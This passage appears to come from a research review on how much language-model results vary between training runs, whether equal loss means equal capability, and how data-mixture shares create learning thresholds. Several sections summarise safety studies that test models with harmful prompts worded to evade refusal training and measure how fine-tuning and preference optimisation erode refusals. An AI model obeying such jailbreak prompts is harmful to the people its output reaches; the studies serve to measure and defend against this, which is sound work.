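| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 10,042 | 25 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 0 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 1,165 | 25 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
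| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.1 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 50 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 6.0 |

Most of these differences are small. A developer who tries a new data mixture once and gains 3 points on ARC Challenge probably has a real improvement, while a gain of 1 point could easily be luck. The spread is largest on the two tests with the fewest questions.

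The low figures for MMLU and GSM8K are less reassuring, because all ten models were close to guessing on MMLU and failed almost every GSM8K problem, which left little room for them to differ. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread stayed roughly constant as scores rose during training, but this can't show what happens with a skill that none of the models has begun to learn.

They also recommend continuous scores, because the average divided by the standard deviation is much higher for them. On HumanEval, switching to continuous scores raises this ratio from about 7 to 124. But the ratio can be high even when models do little better than guessing, because the whole average counts as useful signal. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions where the models scored 23% and guessing gives 20%, the continuous score has a ratio of 255. The difference between two recipes divided by the spread within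 each would be more useful for comparing recipes.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, covered smaller models at several sizes. They extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying both the starting weights and the data order. Average accuracy was similar across seeds at each size, with two exceptions among the 410-million-parameter models. Both of these runs had loss spikes and sudden drops in performance.

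Ten runs are too few to estimate how common such failures are, since two bad runs in ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The method for finding outliers could also miss some, because it flagged only runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. If two of ten runs are equally bad and the other eight are alike, the bad two raise the standard deviation so much that neither passes the cutoff.

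Statistics on the weights showed that the two runs were behaving differently long before their scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict the final scores until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps were complete, when stopping a bad run would save little compute.

### Noise from testing and from fine-tuning

Some apparent differences between runs come from randomness in testing. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports testing nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers. On small mathematics tests, scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. One of these tests has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer adds more than 3 points.

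The hardware used for testing can also change a model's measured accuracy. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy changed by up to nine points depending on the batch size, the number of GPUs and the chip generation. The weights were the same throughout, so none of these differences came from training.

Results for later training stages are mixed. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was about half a point or less for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the differences among three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers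 tested. In all three runs, though, the model always reasoned in Greek, the language it was trained to use.

With only three seeds, neither result is precise. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers, five times for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

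Some of that gap is noise from testing, because the models sampled their answers at random. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, sampling alone would typically produce a gap of at most about 0.05 between the highest and lowest of five identical models. The rest could come from fine-tuning, but this gap was the largest among many combinations, so it probably overstates the usual effect. The main finding was more stable, since fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case.

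### Agreement on individual answers

Similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement. van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual multiple-choice answers of their models using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, kappa between seeds ended at about 0.5. If models choose each of four options equally often, two of them will agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on 62.5%.

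Agreement peaked early in training, at about 0.7 around step 1,000, and fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000, even though accuracy was improving. The researchers suspect that the early models agreed because they all gave the same wrong default answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the same models more closely, using five of the seeds. Instead of final answers, they compared the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

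KL(p‖q) = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability. If one model gives two possible tokens 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they hardly differ.
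2. From step 16 to 256, the models quickly become more alike as they learn how common each word is.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they rapidly grow apart as they start to use the context of each word.
4. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

The loss fell throughout, including in the third phase. Each model was getting better at predicting text, but in its own way.

In the last phase, runs of larger models converged again faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged, and ended up about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. The result supports the idea that the seed matters less in larger models, although the largest model tested had only 410 million parameters and the comparison used just 4,662 tokens of text.

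Models with different seeds agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words were further apart at the end of training than at the start. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that small models struggle to retain what they learn from rare examples. Because ordinary text consists mostly of common words, an average over it will make two runs look more alike than they are on unusual material.

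### Which requests a model fails to refuse

Chang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind, in a study of safety. They started with published 1-billion-parameter models from a collection called DataDecide, which covers 25 data recipes (choices of sources, filtering and mixing) and has three pretraining runs with different seeds for each. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

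Every model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. The prompts were harmful requests, worded to get past a model's safety training. A classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave every model a profile of 3,212 failure rates. For example, a model might fail to refuse one prompt 5% of the time and another 90% of the time. The researchers then measured the correlation between two models' profiles.

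Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even the profiles of two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the correlation between two models was divided by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A model's reliability is how well its profile would correlate with a second profile of the same model. In one set of models, the raw correlation was 0.930 and the reliabilities were around 0.945, so the corrected correlation was 0.930/0.945 = 0.984.

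| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training repeated | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe and pretraining seed, with pretraining repeated | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training made almost no difference to which prompts a model failed on. Repeating pretraining lowered the correlation between two models' failures across prompts by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. Even unrelated models have a fairly high correlation because some prompts are much harder than others for every model to refuse.

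The 0.844 figure comes from only one data recipe, where different seeds gave 0.814, so the small advantage of sharing a seed may not be general. On harmless prompts, which models sometimes refuse by mistake, runs with the same seed agreed less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). Chang and colleagues also made two runs that shared only the starting weights or only the data order with an earlier run. Neither kind of sharing made the models detectably more alike. The models in the first row therefore share one particular pretraining run, including its rounding errors.

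These differences were large enough to identify a run. The researchers matched the profile of a model from the second round of safety training to the correct pretraining run out of 75 every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they succeeded 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of a run they had not used as a reference was much harder, and they succeeded for 24 of 50 models.

The data had a much larger effect on how often a model failed overall than on which prompts it failed. It accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data. A good data recipe can, for example, lower a model's failure rate from 40% to 30% without determining which prompts make up the 30%.

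These results call for caution because the classifier often missed refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, while a human check of them suggested about 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more than models from different runs. The correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run, compared with 0.203 higher using the classifier's labels for the same answers.

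The models are also small and come from one family. With the same data recipe, the gap between repeating safety training and repeating pretraining was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes from one data recipe are too few to establish whether the gap shrinks as models grow. The gap was about the same when the researchers used different safety data.

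If larger models behave similarly, safety tests on one model give only partial information about a second model trained with the same recipe. A developer who repeats pretraining would need to repeat the tests on the new model, even if its average scores match the old one's.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Chang and colleagues estimate that a single model's average failure rate has a standard deviation of 3.44 points around the average for its data recipe. The recipe averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so models from the same recipe varied about as much as the recipe averages did. Comparing two recipes with one model each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

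The standard formula for the number of runs needed per recipe is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a difference of 5 points,

n = 2 × 7.84 × (3.44/5)² = 7.4

so the comparison needs eight runs per recipe. This treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test, which allows for having to estimate it from the same runs, needs nine.

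If each run either learns a skill or misses it, as in the addition experiment, where the runs formed two clusters, a developer may first want to know whether the recipe can produce the skill at all. If 30% of runs succeed, the developer needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, according to the formula for random hyperparameter trials in the previous section.

Madaan and colleagues trained each 7-billion-parameter model on 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. The table uses that figure to estimate the compute needed to answer several questions. The first two rows assume that the standard deviation from the 1-billion-parameter models also holds at 7 billion, which nobody has tested.

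| Question | Runs per recipe | Total runs | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two recipes differ by 5 points in failure rate? | 8 | 16 | 245,000 |
| Do they differ by 3 points? | 21 | 42 | 642,000 |
| Can a recipe produce a skill that 30% of runs learn? | 9 | 9 | 138,000 |
| Does a recipe ever produce a fault that affects 5% of runs? | 59 | 59 | 902,000 |
| Does one recipe succeed 50% of the time and another 30%? | about 90 | about 180 | 2.8 million |

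The last row shows why the random-draw view is so hard to test on large models. Observing one success takes fairly few runs, but measuring how the chance of success changes between recipes or model sizes takes far more.

Repeating only post-training takes much less compute than repeating the whole recipe. For Chang and colleagues' models, pretraining took about 745 hours on H200 GPUs and post-training about 30. Their variance shares imply that post-training accounts for a little over a third of the variance between runs of one recipe. Post-training every base model twice would reduce the number of pretraining runs needed to detect a 5-point difference from eight to about seven, and add roughly 4% to the compute for each run. Repeating post-training cannot reduce the variation from pretraining.

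Madaan and colleagues' runs were also short by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model trained on about 22 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as each of their runs, which would take about 1.6 million A100-hours per run at the same speed. Most developers can repeat only the post-training at that scale. With the models in Chang and colleagues' study, they would have seen almost no change in the list of prompts that a model fails to refuse, although a new pretraining run would have changed it considerably.

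## Whether equal loss means equal capability

Models trained with the same recipe reach nearly the same loss but differ in which prompts they fail to refuse, so equal loss doesn't mean identical behavior. It could still be true that models with the same loss get the same score on each capability test. If so, model size, training length and hyperparameters would affect those scores only through the loss, which a scaling law can predict fairly well. Lourie and colleagues rely on this weaker claim when they use loss to compare small models pretrained on the same data.

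The claim allows for sudden jumps in capability. A skill might appear only at a loss of 2.2, and a developer whose models had all stayed above that would have no warning. But every model that got below 2.2 would gain the skill, whatever its size and settings.

### One curve for models of every size

Equal loss doesn't obviously mean equal capability, because two models could have the same average loss even if one is better at law and the other at chemistry.

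Du and colleagues tested the claim in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They evaluated checkpoints from throughout training on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against the loss. On each benchmark, the points from all three models fell on a single curve. On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996.

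The correlation was weaker on MMLU, at −0.80, because performance stayed flat over much of the loss curve. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in both languages, all three models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is missing in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

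Under this definition, there is no critical model size. The refitted scaling law from the first section gives a loss of 2.2 for a model with 5.7 billion parameters and 114 billion training tokens, and also for one with 2 billion parameters and about 600 billion tokens. Loss values depend on the text and the tokenizer, so these sizes are only an illustration. If loss determines capability, both models should be about to start scoring above chance on MMLU, although one is almost three times as large as the other.

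The evidence for a shared threshold is weaker than the number of models suggests, because only three training runs crossed it, each at a different model size. The 28 smaller models, which had up to 6 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens, also followed common curves, but they all stayed close to chance on the four hard tests. If luck affected when a model learned these skills, three runs would probably not be enough to show it.

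Du and colleagues also plotted published results for Meta's earlier LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. The models mostly followed a common curve, but during the first tenth of its training, the largest scored below smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused the mismatch, but could not test this without the checkpoints.

### The same loss from different data

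Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested a wider range of changes, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each recipe, they plotted a model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points followed a curve of the form

test loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the recipe could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted parameters. The researchers then changed one part of the recipe, retrained the model and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve.

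Changing the model's size, context length, learning rate or weight decay had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it slightly, even when the architecture was Mamba, which doesn't use attention. Changing the pretraining data moved it a long way.

The table shows four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. C4 is a general collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is a collection filtered for educational content. Lower numbers are better.

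| Architecture | Pretraining data | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers | MMLU alone | ARC Easy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 6.25 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 6.34 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on five collections of general text, but their losses on MMLU answers differ by 3.09, so the model trained on educational pages gave the correct answers about 22 times as much probability as the other model did. Equal loss is therefore a poor guide to whether two models with different pretraining data are equally capable.

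When models trained on the same data reach equal loss, their capabilities match well on average but less closely on individual tests. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu had identical losses on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but Mamba assigned about 1.6 times as much probability as Llama to the correct answers on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions.

These results also concern the loss on correct answers, which isn't the same as a capability. The formula fitted Mamba's results on ARC Challenge well, although the model never beat chance there. Accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, as the work on multiple-choice scoring found. Lourie and colleagues did check accuracy, on several tests easy enough for small models, and found that it followed the same trend against loss for two versions of the transformer.

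Even when the training data is the same, equal loss probably does not always mean equal capability. Some published models in the comparison did not fit the expected curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same weights to encode input tokens and to predict output tokens. They also cite earlier work in which adding layers gradually during training changed the relationship between loss and accuracy. Rare skills may be another exception. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with inserted tasks, models with equal loss did equally well on a task only when examples of it were common enough.

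### Scores that don't improve smoothly

The most direct challenge comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They went back to 46 tests from an earlier project and checked whether each score followed a simple curve,

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c come from the fit. Only 18 of the 46 did, or 39%. They sorted all the tests into six categories.

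| Category | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along the fitted curve |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves overall, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve, with a steep rise in the middle |

Most of these categories make forecasting harder but don't contradict the claim that equal loss means equal capability. If a score gets worse as loss falls, two models with the same loss can still have the same score. The breakthrough pattern resembles what Du and colleagues found on MMLU. Noisy tests are better evidence against the claim, because models with almost the same loss get different scores, but a short test can also produce this scatter by chance. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50%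 will typically score about 5 points too high or too low.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between two pretraining collections. They used CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. The RedPajama models scored higher at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher at equal loss on computer code.

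A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code, while C4 has very little. A C4 model must be larger or train longer to reach a given loss on code, and by then it is better at English than a RedPajama model with the same code loss. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses loss to choose training data, but it is consistent with the finding that the relation between loss and test performance holds only when the training data is fixed.

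Some of the irregular results have simpler causes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed a trend and another didn't, because the second group covered too narrow a range of losses. If a score rises by 20 points for each unit that loss falls, and the models' losses differ by only 0.2, the expected improvement is 4 points, which noise can easily hide. CommonsenseQA gave a clean trend in one project and a nonmonotonic one in the other, which used fewer answer choices. One project's software had incorrect answers for another test, which Lourie, Hu and Cho left out of their analysis.

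Lourie and colleagues (2026) add that poor tuning makes test results irregular, and that each later stage of training introduces more tuning problems. This could explain messy graphs of score against compute, because a badly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one trained with the same compute. It is a weaker reply to the 2025 results, which compare scores with loss. If loss determines capability, a badly tuned model should be at an earlier point on the same curve of score against loss.

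### Longer pretraining and worse assistants

The comparisons so far have been between models straight after pretraining, but developers also post-train models before releasing them. Two models that look alike after pretraining may not respond alike to post-training. Among the 278 pretraining runs described earlier, those with similar losses generalised very differently after the same fine-tuning.

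A base model with lower loss can even make a worse assistant. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. It did no better than the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

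To find out why, they trained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so more pretraining still gave a better model after the noise. Beyond some point, the added sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and more pretraining gave a worse model after the noise.

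A simple two-layer network shows how this can happen. The network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. When it learns a feature of strength σ, its loss after the noise changes by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the feature removes σ² of loss, but it also gives the noise something new to damage, at a cost of 2dγ²σ. Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.3. A feature of strength 1 can lower the final loss by up to 0.7, and one of strength 0.5 by up to 0.1. A feature of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.02, so the network would have been better off without it.

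The small models responded similarly to random noise and to fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best rate for each checkpoint helped on some tasks, but very long pretraining still led to worse results on two of the six fine-tuning tasks, and to worse prediction of general text after fine-tuning on four of the six.

The OLMo-1B result has two weaknesses. All of its checkpoints came from one pretraining run in which the learning rate was falling, so later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues also found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But those models were trained on at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B and about 3,200 for the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model. If the decline depends on this ratio, some current models are well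 within the range where the smaller model got worse.

### Six branches with similar test results

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, designed an experiment specifically to compare models that test alike. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens and made six copies. Each copy then trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different source:

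- general educational web pages
- web pages chosen with a different filter
- writing about values and how AI models should behave
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same preference optimisation, which rewarded helpfulness. After supervised fine-tuning, the branches were similar in refusals, instruction following and general capability. During preference optimisation, they all became less likely to refuse harmful requests, but by different amounts. The table compares the first web branch with the safety branch, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

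| | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused after fine-tuning | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Refusal lost in preference optimisation | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Requests refused at the end | 57.3% | 64.2% |

The safety branch started slightly lower but finished about 7 points higher. The result was similar when the researchers replaced preference optimisation with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned the arithmetic about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7%, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal while the safety branch lost 6.1.

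The order of the text mattered too. Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Refusal fell by about 21 points in the branch trained on the safety text last, and by about 36 in the branch trained on it first. This is the most interesting comparison for the question of loss, because the total data was identical. However, Lu and colleagues matched the branches on behavior rather than loss, so it isn't a strict test of whether equal loss means equal capability.

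The safety branch's protection was not the same as better judgment, since the branch also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general capability. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The text about values contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety branch was probably not just repeating phrases it had recently seen.

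The experiment used three seeds for fine-tuning and the later stages, but only one run of each branch's 500-million-token window, so some of the gap could come from chance in those runs. In a repeat with Pythia, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch 10.5, which makes this less likely, although the two branches were less evenly matched at the start.

The effect faded when the window was a smaller share of training:

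| Tokens before the window | Window's share of earlier training | Refusal protected by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure differs from the 8.2-point gap above because it includes test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. The middle result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. Shrinking the window while starting from the 49-billion-token checkpoint gave a similar pattern: 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, and 5 million had almost none.

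A few hundred million tokens at the end of a modern pretraining run would therefore probably make little difference. But mid-training is usually much longer than that. It added almost 9% to the training tokens of the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model. Nobody has tested whether the choice of text for a stage of that size has the same hidden effect in a large model. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers publish what a model was trained on last along with its test scores.

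### Improvement from random rewards

Models can also respond differently to the same reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but assigned the rewards at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to earn a reward as a right one. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The same random rewards often gave no improvement in Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

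Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to Qwen's existing habit of writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. They argue that the training method favors whatever the model already tends to do, because it limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 10% gets no further credit above 12%. A token at 90% would reach its limit only at 108%, so the limit never restricts its increase.

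Other researchers disagree. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the test problems had appeared in Qwen's training data. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and that the gains mostly vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

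In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. They also tested whether the quality of a model's answers alone could explain the gains. They recorded answers from two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and gave the answers random rewards. Then they trained each checkpoint on both sets of answers, with the same rewards, and ran each combination 16 times.

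The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the average gains were 4.5 points for the later checkpoint and 0.6 for the earlier one. With the later checkpoint's answers, they were 13.7 and 2.9. The two checkpoints started from different scores (13.5% and 2.5%), so they were not equally capable, but the results show that the response to training depends on more than the examples and rewards.

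In another comparison, two checkpoints both had 3.5% accuracy before reinforcement learning. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. This is the clearest case of models with equal test scores differing in what they can learn, although an accuracy as low as 3.5% leaves little room to distinguish two models on any test.

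Comparing best runs also exaggerates what a developer should expect. In the experiment with recorded answers, one run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%, a gain of 66.5 points. The average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points, or 72 in total, so the other 15 runs averaged a gain of only about 0.4 points. Mao and colleagues define a checkpoint's potential as the highest average score that an allowed training method can reach within a fixed budget. Measuring this would require repeating post-training many times from each checkpoint, because a single run could easily miss a rare success or happen to find one.

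## Whether a small change in the data mixture can cause a jump

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the pretraining data altered the relation between loss and test results far more than any other change they made. But they replaced one collection of web pages with another, whereas developers usually adjust the shares of the same sources by a few percentage points. Such small adjustments are fairly safe if a model's score on a subject rises steadily with that subject's share of the mixture. However, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where models learned almost nothing from a source until its share passed a critical value.

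### Invented biographies in web text

Gu and colleagues invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They turned these facts into short biographies, with five possible wordings for each kind of fact, and mixed the biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only an exact answer as correct. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

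The dataset had biographies of only 320,000 people, so a run of 32 billion tokens with a mixing ratio of 10% repeats each biography about 100 times. The table shows the results for the 70-million-parameter model after 32 billion tokens, averaged over three seeds.

| Mixing ratio of biographies | Facts recalled | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
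| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

Recall bends sharply upward as the share of biographies grows, but it doesn't jump. A developer who compared shares of 10% and 25% would conclude that the share didn't matter, but above 30% each extra 5 points of share adds 13 to 20 points of recall. The seeds agree closely, with no sign of the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues saw when they varied the share of exam questions, although three seeds could easily miss a rare failure.

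The change looks more abrupt in the 410-million-parameter model, which had to learn facts about 1.28 million people. It recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. But Gu and colleagues tried no ratios in between, and they lacked the resources to repeat most of their experiments with other seeds. When they varied the model size at a fixed ratio, recall similarly stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to above 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture.

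To test whether the models only needed more training, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 20% for 16 times as long. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall stayed near zero. The larger model also learned nothing at 20% after four times the usual training. To reach 40% recall at a ratio of 25%, the smaller model needed more than 2.9 times the number of steps predicted by a power law fitted to higher ratios.

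The scoring view does not explain the result either, because the loss on the biographies showed the same sudden change. Poor tuning does not seem to be the cause, since the pattern held across a fourfold range of batch sizes and a sixteenfold range of learning rates.

Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for a simple skill, calculating the slope between two points. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of this calculation. Models again went from failure to success within a narrow range of sizes and mixing ratios. At a ratio of 40%, a model solved 60% of new problems after seeing less than 5% of all possible problems, so it had learned a procedure rather than a list of answers.

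### Why a model would ignore a source

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a trained model as a store with a fixed capacity of M bits. An ideal model would use each bit wherever it lowers the total loss most. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that a share r of the tokens comes from biographies, and that each fact is needed at a fraction p of the positions in them. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the total loss by r × p. Every person appears equally often, so this value is the same for all the facts.
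2. The rest of the tokens, a share of 1 − r, is web text. If the lowest possible loss on web text is C + A/M^α, one more bit lowers it by Aα/M^(α+1), and lowers the total loss by (1 − r) times that amount. The value of a bit falls as the model grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first.
3. The model should spend all its capacity on web text as long as a bit is worth more there. Biographies become worth storing when the two values are equal, which happens at

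r/(1 − r) = Aα/(p × M^(α+1))

When r is small, the left side is close to r, so the critical mixing ratio is roughly proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)). Below this ratio, the model does not learn the biographies, even if it has more than enough capacity to store them. The 320,000 biographies hold about 46 bits each, or 15 million bits in total. At the 2 bits per parameter measured in earlier experiments, a model with 70 million parameters can store about 140 million bits.

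This is much like Huang and colleagues' finding that narrow networks keep the features with the highest product of frequency and strength. The switch is sudden here because all the biographies are equally common, so they become worth learning at the same point.

To check the exponent, Gu and colleagues made a set of 10,000 biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others, and made it 1% of the mixture. For each model size, they found the frequency below which recall dropped under 80%. This threshold frequency was proportional to 1/M^1.152. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent is 1.283, fairly close to the measured 1.152.

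With the predicted exponent, doubling the model size divides r/(1 − r) by 2^1.283, or 2.43. The measured exponent gives 2.22. If the critical ratio is 30% at 70 million parameters, r/(1 − r) starts at 0.43, and the theory gives these critical ratios for the same biographies:

| Parameters | Critical ratio, predicted exponent | Critical ratio, measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30% | 30% |
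| 140 million | 15% | 16% |
| 280 million | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 560 million | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The main experiments fit the formula less well. The 410-million-parameter model had four times as many people to learn, so each biography was a quarter as common in its source. Adjusted for that, the formula predicts a critical ratio of about 15%, or 18% with the measured exponent. But the model learned almost nothing at 30%, or at 20% even with the longer training.

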